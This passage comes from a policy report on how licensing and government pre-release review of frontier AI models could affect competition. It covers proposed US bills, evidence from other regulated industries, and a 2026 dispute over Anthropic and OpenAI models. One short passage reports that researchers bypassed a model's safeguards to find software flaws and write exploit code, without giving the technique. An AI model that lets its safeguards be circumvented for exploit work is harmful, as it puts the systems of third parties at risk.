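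This calculation assumes that the competitor who overtakes the model doesn't have to wait. If every developer waits a month for every release, each lead starts and ends a month later, and nobody's lead gets shorter. Delay changes the ranking when some developers wait longer than others. Foreign developers may not have to wait at all, and an incumbent whose systems the reviewers know may get an answer in two weeks while a newcomer waits six.

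Waiting times can also grow without anyone intending it. If an agency can review two models a month and developers submit three, six models will be waiting after six months, and the next applicant will wait three months for its review to begin. Officials then have to decide which models to review first, and large companies' customers, including other government agencies, will probably press for those companies' models.

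A deadline after which the developer may go ahead limits this delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. This would keep a newcomer from waiting indefinitely, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

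### Thresholds as exemptions

The simplest way to keep a rule from overburdening small developers is to exempt them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does this with three levels, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer must also publish a risk framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one must also retain an independent verification organization, which is a private assessor with a government license and access to the company's unredacted records.

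A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For the top level, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money but has almost no revenue therefore stays at the lowest level. The most expensive duty, paying for an assessor, begins at the top level, where companies can afford it. If an assessor cost $50 million a year, a developer that had just passed $5 billion in three-year revenue would pay about 3 percent of its annual revenue. This case corresponds to the market with an *F* of 1,000 in the entry model.

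A compute threshold that suits today's market can become outdated in two ways. First, as chips improve, computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller developers. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price fell by 30 percent a year, it would cost about $17 million in five years. Second, better training methods get more capability out of each operation, so developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

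The FRONTIER Act deals with only the first problem. An official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This protects small developers from a rule that would otherwise gradually come to cover them. However, if somebody trained a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that developer. Letting the official lower the threshold would remove the need for a new law, but small developers would then be unsure whether next year's model would need an expensive assessment.

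Compute thresholds can also catch people who never did any large-scale training. The bill counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). On a literal reading, a university that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer, even though it did only a tiny share of the computing. Its duties would be light under this bill but could be ruinous under a law that required a full license of anyone who met the same definition.

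### Pauses and speed limits

A pause on training has the same effect as requiring a license and issuing none for a while. Its effect on competition depends on which training the government prohibits. Suppose a newcomer is 12 months behind the leader but progresses one and a half times as fast, so that it would catch up in two years. A one-year pause on all advanced training would keep it 12 months behind for that year, while the leader kept selling the better model and the newcomer kept paying its staff. The companies' ranking would stay the same, and some of those near the bottom may run out of money.

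If the pause instead stops only work beyond the present frontier, the newcomer keeps training while the leader waits, and it catches up in eight months. This kind of pause makes the market less concentrated, at least among developers who can afford to reach the frontier.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most prominent American proposal for a pause on September 3, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from his office, Sanders said that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. The bill could still protect Big Tech companies' market positions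 if the new agency defined advanced AI broadly.

It could also harm the incumbents first. The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks," and a strict regulator could decide that the best models already on sale meet that definition. The incumbents would then lose their main products, while developers of weaker models could keep selling theirs.

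A limit on the speed of progress, like a pause, could preserve the leader's advantage. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from December 2026, would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. If every company had the same limit, no newcomer could improve faster than the leader, so the gap between them would last as long as the rule. CAISI could avoid this by limiting only the companies at the frontier. That would also make sense for security, because a developer that is catching up only adds capabilities that already exist elsewhere. It would still be another company that could lose control of a model or have its weights stolen.

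### The American proposals

Proposals to license frontier models predate these bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and considered licenses as one way to enforce the standards. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models.

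The Office of Sen. Blumenthal gave GPT-4 as the example of a model that would need a license. Many much smaller developers have since passed GPT-4's level, and some of their models run on a single workstation. A law that required a license for any model at that level would now cover a large part of the industry, including developers far from the frontier.

Congress has not passed any of the later proposals, and they differ a good deal in what they would let the government stop.

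| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power to refuse or stop | Small and open developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Release of a model above a compute threshold | Energy Department runs the tests | Bars release by anyone who doesn't take part, but gives no verdict on the model | No exemption by revenue; open release counts |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Frontier model and revenue above $50 million; more duties above $500 million | Private auditors with a CAISI license | Relies on plans, audits and fines | Leaves out developers with the least revenue |
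| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties with size | Private assessors; Commerce secretary in emergencies | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Lighter duties; publishing weights can require a new report |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Most advanced models | Federal government, with challenges in court | Could block a release | Models below the frontier stay outside |
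| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | "Advanced" AI, as the regulator defines it | New federal AI department | Ban, pause, then permission to develop | Depends on the regulator's definition |

Of the entries in this table, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, now before the House) creates a license in the strict sense. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new department would issue credentials for work on advanced AI, and that applicants would have to open their data centers and computer systems to it. The department's head could move the threshold as the technology advanced. The bill combines all four costs at their highest, since the license comes before development, has no fixed standard yet, and carries prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations.

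Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he presented in the week before December 4, 2026, is the other clear licensing proposal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They think this would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does. Because the decision would come after training, a refusal would waste the developer's largest investment.

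The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes close to a license without requiring an application. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block them. Permanent evaluators might shorten the wait for a large company, while a small one would depend on the agency having an evaluator available. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

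The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal, requires developers to join a testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that takes part may release its model whatever the tests find, so the bill doesn't create a license. But it sets no deadline for a test and doesn't define when a developer has taken part sufficiently. A slow or hostile department could therefore block a release by delaying the test or ruling that the developer hasn't done enough.

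The bill also covers anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system, and its fines start at $1 million a day regardless of the company's size. A 30-day violation would cost at least $30 million. Google could easily pay that, but a small open-weight developer probably couldn't. The program would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licenses. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025 as the latest action.

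The draft Great American AI Act would license auditors rather than developers. Large developers would have to hire verification organizations that CAISI licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the threshold for large developers is $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Even the lighter duties would apply only above $50 million in revenue, whereas state laws set no minimum revenue for theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Small developers would therefore be better off under this draft than under the state laws it would replace for three years.

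Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published that draft for comment in June 2026 and turned its frontier-model rules into the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23. Under the July version, developers don't need permission. To intervene, the commerce secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk and issue an order, and must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing.

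An emergency order could still erase a developer's whole lead. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, for a total of 135 days, which is longer than a four-month lead. The secretary could also renew the final order after a new finding. The orders can apply to developers at all three levels, so small firms aren't exempt. But the July version makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would make it harder for an agency to impose an unofficial licensing requirement on the same grounds.

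The strongest security objection to this design is that an emergency order comes too late once people have downloaded a model's open weights. Only the largest companies would have a permanent assessor who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Exempting smaller developers from this requirement protects competition, but it also makes officials less likely to learn of the danger in time.

The licensed assessors could themselves become a bottleneck. They would need AI expertise and independence from the AI industry, and few organizations have both. The government would have to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the flaw. Assessors would therefore have good reason to be strict, and perhaps to prefer clients whose systems they already know. The bill accounts for some of this by requiring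 a yearly report to Congress on the assessor market and assessors' independence.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill still relies on independent verification and lets the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws in place, so a small developer might have to comply with those too.

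It is not yet clear whether the Senate draft of September 2026 amounts to a license, because the negotiators published no text. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to a later account in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send auditors to test its products.

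The draft would work much like the FRONTIER Act if the secretary could ask for this proof only after release, but it would in effect be a license if developers had to supply the proof beforehand and wait for an answer. Court review offers limited help because a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model's lead over its competitors, and an incumbent is better able to pay for lawyers and withstand the delay.

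The talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, as saying the committee could take up a bill only after the November election. President Trump had said two weeks earlier that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggests he might veto a bill. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

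## What licensing did to competition in other industries

Nobody has yet measured how licensing affects competition among AI developers. Economists have studied comparable rules in other industries, and their results vary more than the entry model would suggest. The main difficulty in these studies is nearly always estimating what would have happened without the rule.

### Compliance costs: websites and apps in Europe

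The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 25, 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data, makes them keep records and often obtain consent, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It shows how compliance costs can affect a market even when companies do not need a license to operate.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a French connection and recorded each site's vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, so vendor concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

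Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favored large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. The second reason matters for AI because a rule that costs incumbents as much as anyone else can still help them when nervous customers move to the supplier they think regulators are least likely to punish. In this case, customers moved long before regulators issued the industry's first fines at the end of 2020.

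By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the level of concentration were both back where they had started. Only advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6 percent more concentrated. The effect may not have been temporary, though, because vendor use had been growing for more than a decade and might have grown further without the law. The study also had no clean comparison group, because the law also covers foreign sites that target Europeans. This makes the recovery hard to interpret, although the evidence for the drop in the first week is solid.

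Visitors moved toward large sites as well. According to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites, the law had reduced weekly visits by 5 percent after three months and by 10 percent after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, though nearly a quarter of all sites gained.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent. The lost releases probably included apps that would have become popular, since the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. This makes sense if developers can't tell in advance which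 apps will succeed.

However, Google was removing outdated apps from its store on a large scale at the same time, and Apple's store, which was also subject to the GDPR, had no similar drop (response from the University of Oxford, 2022). Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, but it had been shrinking at nearly that rate before. So the law probably didn't cause the loss of a third of all apps.

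The new requirements did cause some of the loss of apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be too low because the survey reached only developers still in business.

The GDPR also created demand for software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. Before the law, one company, Iubenda, supplied more than 40 percent of the sites that used such tools. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes how newcomers such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly reduced that lead. A requirement that AI developers hire outside assessors could similarly produce competition among assessors while reducing it among developers.

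### Permission to enter: hospitals

American certificate-of-need laws are much closer to licensing. They require healthcare providers to get state approval before opening or expanding a facility or buying certain equipment. As of January 2024, 35 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews several decades of research on them.

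The clearest effect is on surgery centers, which compete with hospitals for profitable operations that don't require an overnight stay. Six states repealed their requirements for these centers between 1991 and 2019. Repeal increased the number of centers per person by more than 40 percent overall and by more than 90 percent in rural areas, compared with states that made no change.

In most states, existing hospitals can formally oppose a newcomer's application. Kentucky's records from 2019 to 2023 show how much this could matter. Among applications that went through a full review, officials rejected 57 percent of those that somebody opposed but only 16 percent of the rest. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, and unopposed ones took 5.4. Incumbents also submitted three quarters of all applications, and most of theirs qualified for a faster review in which competitors had no say.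 (Competitors choose which applications to fight, so some of the opposed ones may have failed anyway.)

Courtemanche and Garuccio found little evidence that certificate-of-need laws raised prices or hospital profits, although fewer competitors would normally be expected to mean higher prices. Results on concentration are mixed. *Does certificate of need law enhance competition in inpatient care market?* (2017) concludes that the laws mostly increased competition, possibly because they also stopped big hospitals from expanding. American hospitals can't freely set prices, since they have to negotiate with insurers and accept what government programs pay. Frontier AI developers don't have that constraint, so the hospital findings are weak evidence that licensing would not raise AI prices.

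The main weakness of this research is that states differ in many ways besides these laws, and few have repealed them. A hospital association paid for the review, although the review's finding that the laws keep out competitors doesn't make hospitals look good.

### Permission to enter: banks

A new American bank needs a charter and, to take insured deposits, approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened each year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. Banks faced new regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, including the Dodd-Frank reforms, and in 2009 the FDIC extended special supervision of new banks from three years to seven. The timing suggests that regulation caused the decline in new banks, but doesn't prove it.

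In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested this with data on new banks in every American county from 1976 to 2013. They estimated how entry depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions, then used the model to predict what entry would have been if only some of these had changed.

| Conditions fed into the model | New banks predicted per year | Fall from 2006 |
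|---|---|---|
| 2006 economy, no change after the crisis | 136 | none |
| 2013 economy, no other change after the crisis | 34 | 75 percent |
| 2006 economy, with all other changes after the crisis | 9 | 94 percent |

The weak economy and low interest rates were therefore enough to explain at least three quarters of the decline. Low rates hurt new banks more than old ones, because new banks have no older loans made at higher rates.

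The 94 percent in the last row covers everything other than the economy that changed at about the same time, including regulation and investors' fear of another crisis, so regulation alone could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of it. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because a would-be founder can have several reasons to stay out. If a quarter of founders would go ahead despite the economy, and 6 percent of those would also go ahead despite everything else, only about two of the original 136 are left.

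Adams and Gramlich also noticed that existing banks had largely stopped expanding into new areas. The FDIC's special rules for new banks can't explain that, so something else must have discouraged them.

*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) counts only nine de novo, or newly chartered, banks in 2023, even though interest rates rose above 5 percent that year. Low rates therefore don't fully explain why so few banks were being formed. Using data from 1960 to 2023, the paper finds that technology had the largest effect, probably because online banking lets a large bank serve distant customers cheaply. A one-standard-deviation increase in business spending on information technology was associated with 88 fewer new banks a year, compared with 57 fewer for the same increase in a new bank's starting capital, which regulators influence, and 34 fewer for pages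 of federal regulation. These measures are rough. Technology spending has grown for decades, so its estimated effect could reflect anything else that changed gradually over the same period, and most pages of federal regulation have nothing to do with banks.

Since January 2025, regulators have been trying to attract new banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, and its *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists 40 applications from that month to early August 2026, compared with 48 in the previous 14 years. In August 2026 the FDIC promised qualified applicants a conditional answer within 120 days, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026).

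So the regulator's attitude matters, but mostly for new kinds of business. The ABA Banking Journal reports that 23 of the 40 applications involve digital assets. Most of those from 2025 were for trust charters, which don't allow a company to take deposits or lend, according to Banking Dive. A 2025 law on digital currencies probably encouraged some of them too. Ordinary banks have been slower to return. Only four new banks opened in 2025, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*, and Reosti (2026) counted seven by mid-September 2026 in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*.

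### Security controls: satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped review the failure. Congress feared that their advice would help China build better missiles, so it passed a law that classed commercial communications satellites as munitions from March 1999. American companies then needed a State Department license to sell a satellite abroad, and often even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer.

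The American share of the world satellite market fell afterward. Published figures differ because some are based on orders and others on revenue or exports, but most show a drop from well over half in the late 1990s to around half or less within a decade. European manufacturers took much of the business. The French company Alcatel developed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of them for a Chinese operator.

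American incumbents didn't gain from these controls. They faced the same foreign competitors a newcomer would have, but with slower approvals. Small American parts makers bore the heaviest burden relative to their sales.

It is hard to say how much of the lost share the rules caused. The telecommunications bust after 2000 cut demand for satellites just as the controls took hold, and European manufacturers were already improving. Customers also ordered at most a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change the shares considerably.

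A law signed in January 2013 let the president relax the controls, and most commercial satellites moved to a more lenient Commerce Department list in 2014. Sales to China remained banned. Undoing the rule took 15 years, although many in the industry had opposed it almost from the start.

### Security controls: encryption

For much of the 1990s, American law also treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home, but export rules usually limited the length of the secret key, which made the exported versions weak. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the 40-bit keys that companies could easily export had about 1.1 trillion, while the 128-bit keys in American web browsers had 2⁸⁸ times as many.

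The limit quickly became outdated. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in about eight days by trying keys on a network of ordinary computers. The government then allowed 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work to break, if the exporter promised to give the authorities a way to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Cheaper computing would also make a fixed compute threshold for AI outdated, but the key limit did a different kind of harm by making exported products less and less safe.

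Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that US rules kept American companies from exporting. The German company Brokat, for example, supplied banks with software that added strong encryption to the export versions of American browsers, which had only weak encryption. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Volunteers also worked around the rules. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, based the project in Canada, and two Australians wrote the code that became OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on.

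As with satellites, the domestic incumbents wanted the controls lifted. Microsoft and Netscape continued to dominate the browser market abroad despite the controls, probably because encryption was only one feature of a browser and customers could add it separately. Nobody has a good estimate of the sales that American companies lost. Industry groups forecast losses of tens of billions of dollars, but they were campaigning against the rules. The software business was also growing so fast that a loss would have been hard to see. The count of foreign products shows that alternatives existed but doesn't measure how many people bought them.

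In January 2000, as courts were starting to treat encryption code as speech, the US government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Developers who published their source code only had to notify officials. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption built to meet the old export limits.

### When inspection opened a market

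A license can also enlarge a market if customers can't judge the product for themselves. Around 1880, Germany, France and several other European countries began banning American pork because of trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasite in undercooked meat. Congress responded in 1890 and 1891 by setting up federal inspection, and officials examined pork for export under microscopes. Germany lifted its ban in September 1891, and other countries soon followed.

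Inspection plausibly helped reopen these markets, but the United States had also threatened to tax German sugar. The bans had protected European farmers as well as consumers' health, and no comparison can now separate these causes.

If the inspection worked, it probably helped packers unknown in Europe the most. Similarly, a hospital that would otherwise buy AI only from Google or OpenAI might consider a small developer if a credible inspector had approved its model. The websites that stayed with Google and Facebook after the GDPR had no official certificate they could use to identify safe small vendors.

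### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

Frontier AI has very high fixed costs, changes within months, faces strong foreign rivals, and could endanger people far beyond its customers. The table ranks the cases by how closely they resemble frontier AI overall, and this ranking is a matter of judgment.

| Case, most similar first | Fixed costs | Speed of change | Foreign rivals | Danger of the product |
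|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Very high | Moderate | Strong | Know-how useful for missiles |
| Encryption | Low | Fast | Many | Hides the messages of criminals and hostile states |
| Websites and apps | Low for most | Fast | Many | Loss of privacy |
| Banks | Moderate | Slow | Few in local banking | Failures can spread |
| Pork | Moderate | Slow | Strong | Disease |
| Hospitals | High | Slow | Almost none | Harm to patients |

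Encryption is the best guide to open-weight models, because software can be cheap to develop, anyone can copy it, and volunteers abroad can continue the work if a government stops it at home. It is a weaker guide to the most capable models, which volunteers can't afford to train.

The satellite and encryption rules restricted exports, so they are better evidence about limits on selling chips or models abroad than about a license to release a model at home. In both cases the controls helped foreign competitors and hurt domestic incumbents. That result depends on foreign companies being able to supply a good substitute. It would also be different under a domestic license that foreign developers also needed, because customers at home couldn't turn to an unlicensed foreign supplier.

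For a domestic license, the less similar industries are the better guide. The GDPR's effect on customers should carry over fairly well, since companies that buy AI models also have reason to prefer suppliers that regulators already trust. The competitors' veto in hospital licensing is easier to avoid, because an agency can review a model without giving other developers a formal right to object, though it would still have to keep them from objecting informally.

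None of these studies measured how much the controls improved security, and the dangers involved were mostly smaller than the ones people fear from frontier AI. A loss of competition too large to justify for safer apps might be acceptable if it prevented a catastrophic attack.

The banking case suggests a way to test whether an AI license caused a loss of competitors. If developers just below the license's threshold kept entering the market while those above it stopped, the license would be a likely cause. If both groups shrank, the cost of chips or a shortage of investment would be a better explanation, unless the smaller developers had given up because they expected to need a license later.

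## Government review of models before release in the United States and China

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, and Congress has not passed any of the bills to require it. But in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models, using an executive order, a 2018 export law and informal requests. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023 and has approved hundreds, so its experience is a rough test of whether prior approval alone concentrates a market.

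### The June 2 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from wide release. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

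Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public has to wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order binds only federal officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer therefore couldn't rely on Section 3(c) if an agency restricted its model under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

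### The directive to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters reporting carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It was sent by letter, was binding, and carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly,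 so it turned both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

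If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, it is hard to see why only Anthropic needed a license, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people suspected the administration of targeting the company. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order.

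Amazon probably had little to gain from the shutdown, since it owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. But a direct competitor could make a similar report, and would profit if officials acted on it before checking whether the competitor's own models had the same weakness.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department the power over remote access that the order relied on. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review. An Anthropic customer with employees in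 Canada sued to overturn the order.

Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations on a government list, which Lutnick could change "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the license requirement for both models, which had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and had promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release.

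That promise falls between a voluntary commitment and an ordinary legal duty. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still under the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 partners on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz,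 2026).

No law or order required OpenAI to do this. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It accepted the limited release as "the strongest path to broader availability" in the following weeks.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light." A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published July 8, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make decisions about releases.

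### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on August 1 and showed it to companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia reportedly attended. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who were at the meetings or heard about them.

People who spoke to Axios for its August 4 *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarizes American press reports, says the capabilities in question are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very likely need review.

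Submitting a model is voluntary. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part and have asked companies for models that are nearly ready for release.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A Chinese academic analysis from Fudan University offers a practical reason. A company like OpenAI controls its model's weights and release date, so the government can test the model before release. Once many people have downloaded a model's weights, a review can no longer hold it back. This explains why the framework exempts open-weight models after release, but not why it exempts them before release, when the developer still has the only copy. Mitchell (2026) reported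 in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

In August, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what process and standards it used to restrict models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from more than 25 organizations on the left and right, asked the administration to publish its AI framework. The framework was still secret on October 13, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

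### Does this amount to a license?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does. In June, the government showed that it could take a model off the market within hours. Two weeks later, it asked a second company to hold back a model, and the company did so until officials were satisfied. Every developer now knows that the government might take its model off the market if it refuses such a request.

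The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but people on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order set up an approval system that is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also called it a "de facto licensing regime."

The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to wait, but critics are asking whether OpenAI could have safely refused. If it couldn't, the approval was a de facto license. There is fairly good evidence that it couldn't. OpenAI said openly that it disliked the arrangement, but accepted it while its main competitor's best models were under a government ban.

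There are other possible explanations. OpenAI may have wanted to please the Defense Department, which is a good customer, or it may have shared some of the officials' worries about hacking. The Anthropic case also fits the theory imperfectly. Anthropic had apparently cooperated and received approval before releasing Fable 5, but Commerce acted anyway, and companies have less reason to cooperate if doing so doesn't protect them.

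A developer could settle much of this by releasing a covered model without offering it for review. If officials did nothing, the White House's account would look much stronger. Xinhua reports that some people in the industry consider such a release risky, so companies may never do it.

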